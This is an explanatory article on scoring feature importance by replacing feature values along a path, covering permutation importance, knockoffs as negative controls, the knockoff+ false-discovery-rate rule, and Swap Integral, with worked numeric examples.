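# Scoring feature importance along a path from a feature's value to its replacement

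## What it means to score a feature by replacing it

Feature importance methods give each input of a machine-learning model a score for how much the model depends on it. Researchers use these scores to check what a model relies on and to learn about the world, such as which of several hundred medical measurements carry information about a disease or which financial ratios precede a bankruptcy. Many of these methods replace a feature's value with another and record what changes. Path methods refine this by moving the value gradually toward its replacement and adding up the changes along the way.

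An analyst can score a feature by replacing its values and measuring how much accuracy a trained classifier (a model that assigns each case to one of several classes) loses. Suppose each row of a table is a company, each column is a feature such as the ratio of gross profit to short-term liabilities, and a label records whether the company went bankrupt. On rows kept back for testing, the classifier is right 90% of the time. If accuracy falls to 84% when the analyst replaces the values in one column and leaves the other columns and the classifier unchanged, the importance of that column is 6 percentage points. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the procedure in 2001 for random forests, using a shuffled copy of the column as the replacement.

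Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give the general form:

importance = (expected loss with the feature replaced) − (expected loss with the feature intact)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, this difference equals the drop in accuracy. Shuffling preserves the column's distribution of values but breaks its link with the label. It also breaks the column's links with every other column, which matters a good deal.

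### Decision boundaries and the data manifold

A classifier with two features can be plotted with one feature on each axis. Suppose the rows of class A form a cloud around (1, 1), the rows of class B form a cloud around (5, 5), and the trained classifier predicts A wherever the two values sum to less than 6 and B elsewhere. Its decision boundary, the set of points where the predicted class changes, is the diagonal line on which the values sum to 6. The two clouds make up what is loosely called the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie and where the classifier had examples to learn from. The lower right and upper left corners of the plot contain no data.

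Now take a row of class A at (1, 2), and let shuffling hand it the value 6 for its first feature, taken from a row in the other cloud. If x is the original value and r the replacement value, the points

x + λ(r − x)

form the lambda path. At λ = 0 the feature has its original value, at λ = 1 it has the replacement value, and a λ above 1 carries it beyond the replacement. The difference r − x is the step, here 5. The second feature stays at 2, so the row slides horizontally across the sheet. It meets the diagonal when the first feature reaches 4, which happens at λ = 0.6, and from there on the classifier predicts B. An analyst who looks only at λ = 1 sees a correct prediction turned into an error, and no trace of where on the way it turned.

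A different replacement gives a different result for the same row and classifier. With r = 1.5, the step is only 0.5, so the row at λ = 1 is at (1.5, 2). It is still inside its own cloud, and the prediction has not changed. The row would cross the boundary only if the analyst continued along the same line to λ = 6.

The row that received the value 6 has another problem. It ended at (6, 2), in the empty lower right corner, where no training example determined the position of the boundary. Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, warn that a classifier's predictions in such regions may be arbitrary, so replacing a feature can lower accuracy even if the feature has no bearing on the label. Ewald and colleagues construct an extreme case with a model that predicts a number. Its two features are exact copies of each other, both independent of the label, and its prediction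 is the first minus the second. On real data the prediction is therefore always zero. Shuffling one feature stops the two from cancelling and raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3. The feature therefore receives an importance of 2, entirely because of points that never occur in real data.

### Global selection and local attribution

Researchers have built path methods both to find which features carry information about the label across a population, such as all companies, and to find which features drove the prediction for a single company. *Relative Feature Importance* (2020) similarly distinguishes global importance over the whole domain from local importance for specific data points. Swap Integral, the area under the curve of accuracy drops along a lambda path, is used for global selection. For local attribution, integrated gradients adds up the gradients of a model's output between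 a reference input and the actual one.

Local and global scores are easy to confuse because many global scores are averages of local ones, as *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out. The accuracy drop is one such average, in which each row contributes 1 if the replacement makes a correct prediction wrong, −1 if it makes a wrong prediction correct, and 0 otherwise. But averaging scores that describe a model does not by itself make them describe the world. A local attribution typically divides up the model's output without using the true label, so its average over ten thousand rows still describes only what changes the output. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) considers population-level explanations better suited to epidemiology and to scientific discovery in general.

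Global scores also differ in what they describe. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature's importance to one fixed model, to a learning algorithm across many training samples, and in the process that generated the data. An accuracy drop measured on one classifier is direct evidence about that classifier. The drop can be zero for a feature that matters in the world if the classifier failed to pick it up, and Ewald and colleagues' example shows that it can be large for a feature that doesn't matter there. Drawing conclusions about the world from the classifier requires a definition of "matters" and some form of control.

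### Null features, false discoveries and power

The definition of a relevant feature in the work on knockoffs comes from *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016). A feature is null if it is independent of the label given all the other features, and relevant otherwise.

This is different from asking whether a feature correlates with the label. Suppose the label equals feature 1, and feature 2 is feature 1 plus a little noise. Feature 2 predicts the label well but adds nothing once feature 1 is known, so it is null. A feature can also be relevant without correlating with the label. If two features are independent fair coin flips and the label records whether they differ, neither flip alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it, so both are relevant. If two columns are identical, both count as null even when the label depends on them, because each is redundant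 given the other. A relevant feature also need not cause the label. It carries information about the label that the other recorded features lack, but that information can come from an unrecorded common cause.

A selection procedure returns a list of features, and two quantities describe how good such lists are. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of null features among those selected:

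FDR = E[ (null features selected) / (all features selected) ]

with the fraction set to zero when the list is empty. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, put it in plain numbers: if a procedure controls the FDR at 10% and has made 100 discoveries, one can expect at most about 10 of them to be false. Power is the expected share of the truly relevant features that end up on the list. A procedure that never selects anything has an FDR of zero and no power.

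Both are averages over hypothetical repetitions. Thanasutives, Ke and Kawahara (2026) stress in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs* that the share of false entries in any one list may exceed the target even when the procedure works as intended.

### Knockoffs as controls

An accuracy drop of 6 points means little without knowing how large a drop a null feature would have produced in the same table. A knockoff supplies the comparison. It is a synthetic copy of a feature that meets two conditions:

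- Whoever generates the knockoffs does so from the features alone, without looking at the label.
- Originals and knockoffs are exchangeable. Swapping any set of features with their own knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns, original and synthetic, unchanged.

With three features, for example, an analyst could swap each of the second and third columns with its knockoff, and no statistical test on the six columns could detect the swap. Sampling knockoffs requires a model of how the features are distributed, but not of how the label depends on them.

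The noisy copy shows why exchangeability is needed. Feature 2 is null but correlates with the label through feature 1, and a classifier may well make some use of it. If the control were a shuffled column, it would correlate with nothing, so feature 2 would outscore it and look relevant. A knockoff of feature 2 correlates with feature 1 as strongly as feature 2 does, and hence with the label too, so feature 2 has no systematic advantage over its knockoff. Candès and colleagues prove in general that swapping null features with their knockoffs leaves the distribution unchanged, even given the label. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2019) accordingly describes the knockoff as a "negative control", like a laboratory sample known to contain no active ingredient.

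Gimenez and colleagues tested the effect of a poor control. They simulated 30 features from a mixture of three correlated Gaussian distributions. Ten determined the label, ten were null but correlated with those, and ten were null and unrelated. With knockoffs drawn from a fitted three-part mixture, the share of false discoveries averaged 0.18 over 40 repetitions, against a target of 0.2. When they drew the knockoffs from a single Gaussian, which missed most of the correlation, the share rose to 0.56. The correlated nulls had high scores and their knockoffs had scores near zero, so the procedure counted those nulls as discoveries. Validity alone is not enough, because a feature used as its own knockoff satisfies both conditions, yet no score could tell the two apart.

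### The feature statistic W and the knockoff+ rule

To use the controls, the analyst trains one classifier on the original columns and the knockoffs side by side, and scores every column. If Z is the score of a feature and Z′ the score of its knockoff, the feature statistic is

W = Z − Z′

A large positive W is evidence that the feature is relevant. Candès and colleagues show that, once their magnitudes are fixed, the W values of null features have independent signs, each equally likely to be positive or negative. This holds for any score where swapping a feature with its knockoff flips the sign of that feature's W and leaves the others unchanged.

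The coin flips make it possible to estimate errors without knowing which features are null. If an analyst selects every feature with W at or above some threshold t, the number of nulls among them has the same distribution as the number of nulls with W at or below −t. That second number cannot exceed the count of all W values at or below −t, which the analyst can simply read off. The knockoff+ rule of Barber and Candès therefore takes the smallest t, among the nonzero magnitudes of the W values, for which

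(1 + number of W at or below −t) / (number of W at or above t) ≤ q

where q is the target FDR, and selects the features with W at or above t. If no t qualifies, it selects nothing.

Suppose ten features have W values of 8.1, 6.4, 5.2, 4.7, 3.0, −2.1, 1.8, 1.2, −0.9 and 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, and q = 0.3.

| t | W at or below −t | W at or above t | Ratio | At most 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
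| 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 | no |
| 0.9 | 2 | 7 | 3/7 = 0.43 | no |
| 1.2 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 | yes |
| 1.8 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 | no |
| 2.1 | 1 | 5 | 2/5 = 0.40 | no |
| 3.0 | 0 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | yes |
| 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | yes |
| 5.2 | 0 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 | no |
| 6.4 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 | no |
| 8.1 | 0 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | no |

The smallest qualifying threshold is 1.2, and the rule selects seven features. Because the ratio does not fall steadily as t rises, 1.2 qualifies but the thresholds between 1.2 and 3.0 do not. Without the added 1 in the numerator, t = 0.4 would have qualified at 2/8, and the rule would have selected all eight positive features. Barber and Candès found, in theory and in simulation, that this correction is necessary when there are very few discoveries.

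The 1 in the numerator also sets a minimum length for the list. Since the numerator is at least 1, the denominator must be at least 1/q. At q = 0.3 that is 3.33, so the rule selects at least four features or none. If three of the ten features had enormous W values and the other seven had W = 0, the ratio would never fall below 1/3 and the list would be empty. At q = 0.1 the minimum is ten. Gimenez and Zou (2018), in *Improving the Stability of the Knockoff Procedure*, identify this minimum as a major source of instability, because when the number of relevant features is close to it, one run may find nearly all of them and the next run none. Gimenez and colleagues say they used a fairly lenient target of 0.3 on real data because of this minimum. On a set of 10,503 records of Polish companies with 64 financial features, their procedure selected four, the fewest the rule allows at that target.

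The magnitude of a W value matters only through its rank. *Asymptotically Optimal Knockoff Statistics via the Masked Likelihood Ratio* (2022) restates the rule as sorting the features by the magnitude of W, then finding the last place in the list at which enough of the signs so far are positive. In the example, that is the eighth place, where seven of the eight signs are positive. A good score therefore gives relevant features positive signs and ranks them ahead of the nulls, whose signs are random.

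### Where path integration came from

With valid knockoffs, the FDR guarantee holds for any score the analyst uses, so a better score improves only power. In 2019, Gimenez and colleagues looked for a better score, starting with two that measure the accuracy drop only at λ = 1. Permutation replaces a column with its shuffled values, and Swap exchanges a feature with its knockoff. When they plotted W against λ, they saw that λ = 1 did not always best separate relevant features from null ones, so they proposed integrating over the whole path instead. They describe their aim as locating the classifier's decision boundaries within the data manifold, since boundaries found there are likely to belong to relevant features. On that view, the task is to choose a direction in which to move each feature and track the boundaries it crosses. A single numeric feature can only move up or down, and the length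 of the step determines how soon, in units of λ, it reaches each boundary.

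## Choosing a replacement value that real data could contain

The replacement value r determines where a lambda path ends at λ = 1, and therefore which way the feature moves and how fast. A table of real data offers three sources for it. A shuffled value comes from another row picked at random. A conditional draw comes from the distribution that the feature has among rows with the same values of the other features. A knockoff follows that distribution too, but it must also be exchangeable with the original, jointly with the knockoffs of all the other features. (Integrated gradients mostly uses a fixed baseline instead.)

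Suppose two features follow a joint normal distribution, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The three replacements for feature 1 then have these properties:

| Replacement | Values in rows where feature 2 equals 2 | Correlation with feature 2 | Correlation with the replacement for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled value | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 |
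| Conditional draw | mean 1.8, standard deviation 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Knockoff | mean 1.8, standard deviation 0.44 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If only one feature changes, a conditional draw and a knockoff are equally realistic. They differ in the last column because conditional draws made separately for each feature fit the original data but not one another, so they cannot serve as exchangeable controls.

### Why shuffling sends rows away from the data

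In the original table, rows with a high value of feature 2 nearly always have a high value of feature 1. Shuffling replaces each value of feature 1 with one from anywhere in the column, regardless of feature 2. The two features differ by more than 1.41 in about 0.16% of the original rows and in 32% of rows after the shuffle.

Clusters make this worse. If the data form m equally large clusters that differ in the shuffled feature, the new value comes from a different cluster with probability 1 − 1/m, which is 50% for two clusters and 95% for twenty. In simulations by Gimenez and colleagues, the power of Permutation fell steadily as the number of clusters rose.

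This would be harmless if the model were still accurate far from its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested two kinds of model there. They generated 200 points with two features correlated at 0.9 and a label equal to feature 1 plus noise, so feature 2 was irrelevant. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average label of the training points in the same rectangle.

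The corner where feature 1 is high and feature 2 is low contains almost no rows, so a rectangle that covers it must stretch until it reaches data, either upward to rows where both features are high or sideways to rows where both are low. Trees whose rectangle stretches sideways predict a low label in the corner, although feature 1 is high there. Lowering feature 2 in a row with a high feature 1 then changes the forest's prediction, and feature 2 receives a positive importance although it is irrelevant. Neural networks failed differently. Across 100 networks trained on such data, the predictions varied far more in the empty corners than near the data, and these fluctuations also count as importance.

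The effect is large enough to reorder features. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with a linear effect on the label. The first five had a coefficient of 1, and only features 1 and 2 were correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked these two above the other three for both forests and networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order, because a straight line fitted to linear data stays accurate where there is no data. The problem requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch call very common. In their plainest example, a model includes sex and pregnancy status, and shuffling pregnancy status makes the model evaluate pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

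### How a shuffled knockoff can hide a relevant feature

Using knockoffs as controls partly solves this problem. Shuffling distorts the scores of a feature and its knockoff alike, and the false discovery rate stays under control. But the method loses power, as Gimenez and colleagues illustrate with a network trained on two columns, one relevant feature and its knockoff.

The earlier plot, with clouds around (1, 1) and (5, 5), can illustrate their example if the vertical axis now shows the knockoff. A knockoff usually comes from the same cloud as its original, so the two values are both low or both high. The training data contain very few rows where they disagree, so the network can learn a diagonal boundary that uses both. As before, shuffling the feature can move a row of class A from (1, 2) to (6, 2), where the network predicts B. Shuffling the knockoff can move the row to (1, 6), where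 the network also predicts B, although the knockoff carries no information of its own about the label. Both columns therefore receive a high score, the feature statistic W is close to zero, and the selection rule misses a relevant feature.

Swap instead replaces each column with its counterpart, so the row moves to (2, 2) or (1, 1) and stays in its cloud. That removes the false drop for the knockoff. In this simple case it also removes the drop for the feature, because neither move reaches the boundary. A realistic replacement prevents misleading changes in the prediction but may not produce informative ones, because at λ = 1 it detects only boundaries that lie between the original value and a nearby one.

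### Conditional permutation

Statisticians had looked for a more realistic shuffle well before 2019. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) explains the aim with an example from hospitals. Hospitals that treat more serious cases have more complications after surgery and more deaths, so complication rates and mortality are correlated. The correlation disappears among patients with similar severity of illness. Shuffling the complication rate across all hospitals breaks its links with both mortality and severity, so it can receive a high score even if it doesn't help predict mortality once severity is known. Shuffling it only among hospitals with similar severity preserves its link with severity.

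Strobl and colleagues use the fitted forest's cut points to divide the feature space into cells. They treat rows in the same cell as similar and shuffle within each cell. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) later made a threshold in this algorithm adjustable, so that the analyst can move the score closer to the conditional or the ordinary version.

Strobl and colleagues also traced part of the inflation in scores to how trees are grown, which a different replacement cannot change. Trees are built one split at a time, so a split may use a feature that merely correlates with an influential one. They simulated twelve features, of which the first four correlated at 0.9 and had coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. When each split had several candidate features, the trees' first splits used the features with coefficients 2 and 0 more often than uncorrelated features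 with coefficients of −5. The forest therefore relies on those features to some extent, and a score that describes the forest will reflect that.

For numeric features, a common alternative is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among rows, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that this can still produce impossible values. When two features range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fall outside that range. They instead convert each feature to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back, which keeps every new value within the observed range. They prove that the result has the right distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted features jointly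 follow a multivariate normal distribution.

Their results on housing data show that the choice of replacement value can matter much more for some models than for others. They trained a linear regression with interaction terms to predict house values in Boston. When they shuffled ZN, a zoning variable and the most important feature by this measure, the expected squared error rose by about 220. The variance of house values is only about 84, so predicting the average for every house would have given a much smaller error. The importance of ZN fell to 0.72 with their restricted shuffle and to 54 with knockoffs drawn on the normal scale. For a random forest on the same data, the restriction changed the scores much less. A forest averages training labels, so it cannot predict values outside their range, whereas interaction terms can grow without limit.

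### Faithfulness to the model and to the data

Some statisticians defend the ordinary shuffle on the ground that it measures what the model does. The case is clearest for a linear model fitted by least squares. Hooker and Mentch show that its expected importance under shuffling is

2β² × (sum of squared deviations of the feature from its mean)

where β is the coefficient of the feature. This depends on the coefficient and the spread of the feature, and correlation with other features plays no part. With a conditional draw, the spread gives way to the variance that remains once the other features are known. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, this is 19% of the original variance. Borgonovo and colleagues find nearly the same ratio in Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature design. The true importance of features 1 and 2 under conditional replacement falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when their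 correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, even though their coefficients stay at 1.

If one feature is an exact copy of another, a conditional draw returns the original value, so the importance is zero however heavily the model uses the column. The ordinary shuffle avoids this problem. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that, for a regression model with independent draws and squared changes in the prediction, the score is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model responds to an applicant's age should therefore prefer a replacement that ignores the other columns, since a conditional draw could miss the effect if those columns reveal the age. Testing unusual inputs also makes sense if the model may receive them in use.

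Correlated features can deserve credit for other reasons. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010) argues that the application determines whether their higher scores are a bias or an advantage. In genetics, for instance, markers that correlate with a functional variant can help to locate it. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter, calls such scores "not outright wrong" because there are several concepts of importance, but adds that they may surprise people used to regression coefficients.

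Much of the dispute goes away once the question is specified. A search for relevant features needs a replacement value that is consistent with the other features, because the definition of relevance holds them fixed. Describing how one model behaves on arbitrary inputs doesn't require this consistency, but replacements that ignore the other features are still harder to defend for flexible models than for linear ones. Hooker and Mentch's networks agreed near the data and disagreed away from it, so a score that depends on regions without data may be true of one network and false of another trained on the same kind of data.

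### Drawing a knockoff from a Gaussian mixture

Realistic replacements require a model of the features. For clustered data, Gimenez and colleagues use a Gaussian mixture, in which a row belongs to component k with probability w(k) and its features follow a normal distribution with that component's mean μ(k) and covariance matrix Σ(k). The analyst estimates these quantities from the features alone, then draws a replacement x̃, called a knockoff, for each row x.

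1. Draw a component k from its posterior distribution, which gives the probability that the row came from each component:

   P(k | x) = w(k) N(x; μ(k), Σ(k)) / [sum over all components j of w(j) N(x; μ(j), Σ(j))]

2. Draw the whole knockoff row from that component's conditional Gaussian:

   x̃ ~ N( x − D Σ(k)⁻¹ (x − μ(k)), 2D − D Σ(k)⁻¹ D )

Here N(x; μ, Σ) is the normal density at x, and D is a diagonal matrix that the analyst chooses for each component. Larger entries in D make the knockoffs differ more from the originals, because within a component the covariance between a feature and its knockoff equals the feature's variance minus its entry in D. With D = 0, the knockoff is an exact copy and therefore useless. The entries cannot be too large, because 2Σ(k) − D must remain positive definite for the joint distribution to exist.

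The proof that this works starts within a single component, where the originals and knockoffs are jointly normal. Both sets have covariance matrix Σ(k), and the covariance between them is Σ(k) − D. Since D is diagonal, swapping any feature with its own knockoff leaves all these entries unchanged. Averaging over the components preserves this symmetry.

Suppose the clouds around (1, 1) and (5, 5) contain equal numbers of rows, and within each cloud the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The row at (1, 2) has a squared distance of 1 from the first centre and 25 from the second, so the odds that it came from the first cloud are e¹² to 1, or about 163,000 to 1. If D is the identity matrix, the second step is a fresh draw from the chosen cloud. The replacement for the first feature then lies between about −1 and 3 in 95% of draws, whereas a shuffle would pick a value from the other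 cloud half of the time. For a row halfway between the clouds, at (3, 3), both clouds are equally likely, and all the knockoffs of that row come from whichever cloud the first step selects.

Gimenez and colleagues extend the idea to other models with hidden variables, such as hidden Markov models. They sample the hidden variables given the observed ones, then sample knockoffs from the local distributions that the hidden variables imply.

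The quality of the sampler depends on how well the model fits the data. In the test with three correlated Gaussians, where the share of false discoveries rose from 0.18 to 0.56, the single Gaussian failed because it treated the distances between clusters as ordinary variance. The diagonal then dominated its covariance matrix, so the sampler treated the features as almost independent. These knockoffs would also be poor replacement values, because many draws from one wide Gaussian fall in the gaps between clusters. The importance scores in this test were the absolute coefficients of a logistic regression, so the test is evidence about the quality of the controls, not about path integration.

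A mixture does not have to match the true distribution exactly. Gimenez and colleagues generated features from a mixture of t-distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians, and fitted Gaussian mixtures to them. The procedure controlled the FDR once the fitted mixture had enough components. For their three real datasets, they used a standard criterion to select 9, 15 and 25 components. They could not check the FDR on these datasets because they could not draw new datasets from the unknown true distributions.

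### The duplicated column

Gimenez and colleagues write that replacing a feature with its knockoff yields points that still belong to the original data distribution. This is true of the original features. Replacing feature 1 with its knockoff and keeping features 2 to p gives p values with the same joint distribution as a real row. But the classifier has 2p inputs, because it trains on the features and their knockoffs together. Swap replaces one column at a time, so the knockoff's value is copied into the feature's column but also stays in its own, and the classifier receives the same number twice.

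Barber and colleagues state exchangeability only for a two-way swap, in which a feature and its knockoff trade places. A one-way replacement can produce a row unlike any in the training data.

The two normal features with a correlation of 0.9 show how this happens. If both entries of D are equal, they can be at most 0.2. At that limit, each feature and its knockoff add up to the same total in every row:

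| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Knockoff 1 | Knockoff 2 | Total for 1 | Total for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two-way swap of feature 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One-way replacement of feature 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The pair (1.5, 1.4) in the first two columns is ordinary, but the full row of four values breaks a relation that held throughout training, so the classifier still has to extrapolate. A standard recipe for Gaussian knockoffs sets the entries of D as large as this limit permits, to make knockoffs differ from their originals. The mixture sampler requires D to stay strictly below the limit, so the relation is only approximate and the violation is less extreme.

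The effect of duplication is often milder than this. When a single feature and its knockoff come from the same cloud, the duplicated pair lies in that cloud too. The harm also depends on whether the classifier has learned to use the relation that duplication breaks. A knockoff still keeps the row closer to the data than a shuffled value does, because a shuffled value can be inconsistent with both the original features and the knockoffs. But the claim that swapped points stay in distribution holds only for the features, not for the classifier's full input.

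A two-way swap would avoid the problem, but it cannot provide the score because the feature and its knockoff would undergo the same change, so W would always be zero.

The FDR guarantee still holds after the duplication, because exchanging a feature with its knockoff before training still flips the sign of its W. Gimenez and colleagues prove that it holds even when training is random, as long as the W values of the other features keep their distribution. The argument depends on training with both sets of columns. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) point out in *Semi-knockoffs* that it fails if we instead take a model already trained on the original features and measure how much its performance drops when a knockoff replaces one of them. Exchanging another feature with its knockoff then changes the model's inputs, and so changes the score of the feature under study.

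### Detecting invalid knockoffs and doing without exact ones

Knockoffs from an estimated model are never exactly valid. Barber and colleagues prove that the resulting inflation of the FDR is at most proportional to the errors in the estimated distribution of each feature given the others. Their bound covers every possible importance score, so the inflation in a particular analysis may be much smaller. An analyst cannot compute those errors without knowing the true distribution, so they need some way to check the knockoffs themselves.

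In *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), Romano, Sesia and Candès use general two-sample tests to check whether samples have the same distribution before and after a swap. One test measures how often a point's nearest neighbours come from its own sample. If the distributions are the same, this happens half the time.

In *When Knockoffs fail*, Blain, Thirion and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell original rows from knockoff rows. If the knockoffs are valid, its accuracy on held-out rows should stay near 0.5, and a clearly higher accuracy proves that they are invalid. They applied this test to functional MRI brain scans with 1,556 samples and 1,000 features, and simulated the labels so that they knew which features were relevant. For standard Gaussian knockoffs, the classifier reached an accuracy of 0.95, and all five selection methods they tried made too many false discoveries. In separate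 simulations with Gaussian data, standard knockoffs stopped controlling the false discovery rate as the correlation between neighbouring features grew. The Gaussian assumption was correct there, so the failure came from estimating the covariance matrix from 500 samples of 500 features.

Knockoffs can be invalid even when the accuracy is 0.5, because the classifier compares whole tables and ignores which knockoff row belongs to which original. Blain and colleagues took valid knockoffs and reassigned half of them to the wrong rows. This made the two tables no easier to tell apart, but the procedure no longer controlled the FDR. If all the knockoff rows are in random order, replacing one feature with its knockoff is the same as replacing it with a shuffled value. Blain and colleagues therefore add a second check. They find the assignment of knockoffs to originals that minimises the total distance,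 and reject the knockoffs if it differs from the actual assignment. They stress that knockoffs can pass both checks and still be invalid.

They also propose building knockoffs without estimating a covariance matrix. For each feature, they fit a regression on all the others, shuffle the errors, and add them to the predictions. On the brain scans, this lowered the classifier's accuracy to 0.51 and restored control of the FDR. They offer a proof that the method becomes valid as the sample grows, but an earlier example casts doubt on this. If we apply the method to the two features with a correlation of 0.9 and shuffle each feature's errors independently, we get the conditional draws from the first table, whose correlation with each other is 0.73. More data would not close that gap. Reyero Lobo and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2024 paper, say that their own similar construction does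 not produce valid knockoffs, and that valid ones would need sequential sampling and assumptions about the distribution. The empirical results of Blain and colleagues therefore support their method better than the general proof does.

Mason and Fei (2025), in *Novel Knockoff Generation and Importance Measures with Heterogeneous Data*, also start from regressions, but they generate knockoffs of the errors with an existing method instead of shuffling them. For a categorical feature, they draw a category using the estimated probabilities given the other features, so a table can mix numbers and categories. They argue that the approach also suits clustered data if the errors have the same covariance in every cluster. In their simulations, it controlled the FDR better than existing methods.

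Reyero Lobo and colleagues give up exact knockoffs. They replace a feature first with a draw from its distribution given the other features, then with a draw from its distribution given the other features and the label, and compare the model's losses. For a null feature, the label adds no information about its value, so both draws have the same distribution and either loss is equally likely to be larger. For a relevant feature, the label helps to recover the original value, so the second draw tends to produce the smaller loss. The difference in losses can replace W in the knockoff selection rule, and the method works with an already trained model. Their FDR guarantee assumes that the analyst knows the average value of each feature given the others, both with and without the label. For estimated averages, they prove that the two loss distributions converge for null features under regularity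 conditions, and conjecture that the signs of the differences behave as the selection rule requires.

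## Computing Swap Integral and Permutation Integral

Once every column has a replacement, an analyst can compute all four scores by training one classifier and running it on altered copies of the table. The accuracy-drop curve of a column is

D(λ) = (accuracy with the column intact) − (accuracy with the column at x + λ(r − x))

Swap and Permutation are the height of this curve at λ = 1, and their integral versions are the area under it up to an integration limit Λ:

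Z = ∫ D(λ) dλ, from λ = 0 to λ = Λ

| Score | Replacement for a feature | Replacement for its knockoff | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | the feature's own values, shuffled | the knockoff's own values, shuffled | D(1) |
| Swap | the knockoff | the feature | D(1) |
| Permutation Integral | the feature's own values, shuffled | the knockoff's own values, shuffled | area under D up to Λ |
| Swap Integral | the knockoff | the feature | area under D up to Λ |

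For p features, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Generate a knockoff for every feature and put the two sets side by side, which gives 2p columns.
2. Train one classifier on all 2p columns.
3. Measure its loss on the intact table. For a classifier this is the share of wrong predictions, and it serves as the baseline loss.
4. Pick a column and a value of λ from a grid. Replace the column with x + λ(r − x) and leave the other 2p − 1 columns as they are.
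5. Record the loss on the altered table and subtract the baseline loss. The result is D(λ).
6. Repeat for the other values of λ on the grid and add up the area under the curve, which gives the column's score Z.
7. Do the same for every column, then subtract each knockoff's score from its feature's score to get W.

For Permutation Integral, the analyst shuffles each column once and uses that shuffle for every λ, since otherwise a row would not move along a line.

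Gimenez and colleagues integrate to λ = 10 in all their experiments. They describe the calculation in a slightly different order, plotting W against λ and taking the area under that curve. The result is the same because the integral of a difference is the difference of the integrals. Dividing the area by Λ would give the average accuracy drop along the path, which is easier to interpret. The selected features would not change, because the W values would keep their signs and ranking.

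The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate, because the scores depend on changes in accuracy. However, Gimenez and colleagues note that a weak classifier may lead to few discoveries.

### Four rows worked by hand

Suppose the trained classifier predicts 1 if the feature x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, ignoring the knockoff. It gets all four rows of this table right, so the baseline loss is 0.

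| Row | x | Knockoff | Label | Path of x | Prediction turns wrong at λ = | Length of path with a wrong prediction, up to λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 − 2λ | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 − λ | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 − λ | never | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 0 | −1 + 4λ | 0.25 | 4.75 |

At λ = 1, rows 1 and 4 are wrong, so the Swap score is 2/4 = 0.5. Row 2 has only moved from 2 to 1, which is still above 0. It reaches the boundary at λ = 2, so it adds to the integral but not to Swap. Row 3 moves away from the boundary, so it adds to neither.

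The exact integral up to λ = 5 is the average of the last column:

(4.5 + 3 + 0 + 4.75) / 4 = 3.0625

A program that can only run the classifier does not know where the crossings are. It evaluates the loss on a grid and estimates the area from those values. With a spacing of 0.5, the grid gives:

| λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | each grid point from 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rows | none | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
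| Loss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The trapezoid rule multiplies each interval's width by the mean of the losses at its two ends. The first four intervals contribute 0.125, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3125, and the six intervals from 2 to 5 contribute 0.375 each. The total is 3.1875, which is 0.125 too high.

The error arises because the trapezoid rule in effect places every crossing halfway between two grid points. This is correct for row 4, which crosses at 0.25. Rows 1 and 2 land exactly on the boundary at λ = 0.5 and λ = 2, where the classifier already predicts 0, so the rule counts each as wrong from a quarter of a unit too early. If the classifier predicted 1 at exactly 0, the rule would count both a quarter of a unit too late, and the estimate would be 2.9375. In large tables such errors partly cancel. A worse error can occur when a row crosses a boundary and crosses back between two neighbouring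 grid points, because the grid misses both crossings. This is most likely for rows with long steps, such as row 4, which moves two units between grid points.

The classifier does not use the knockoff, so the knockoff's curve is zero everywhere. W is therefore 0.5 for Swap and 3.1875 for the trapezoid version of Swap Integral.

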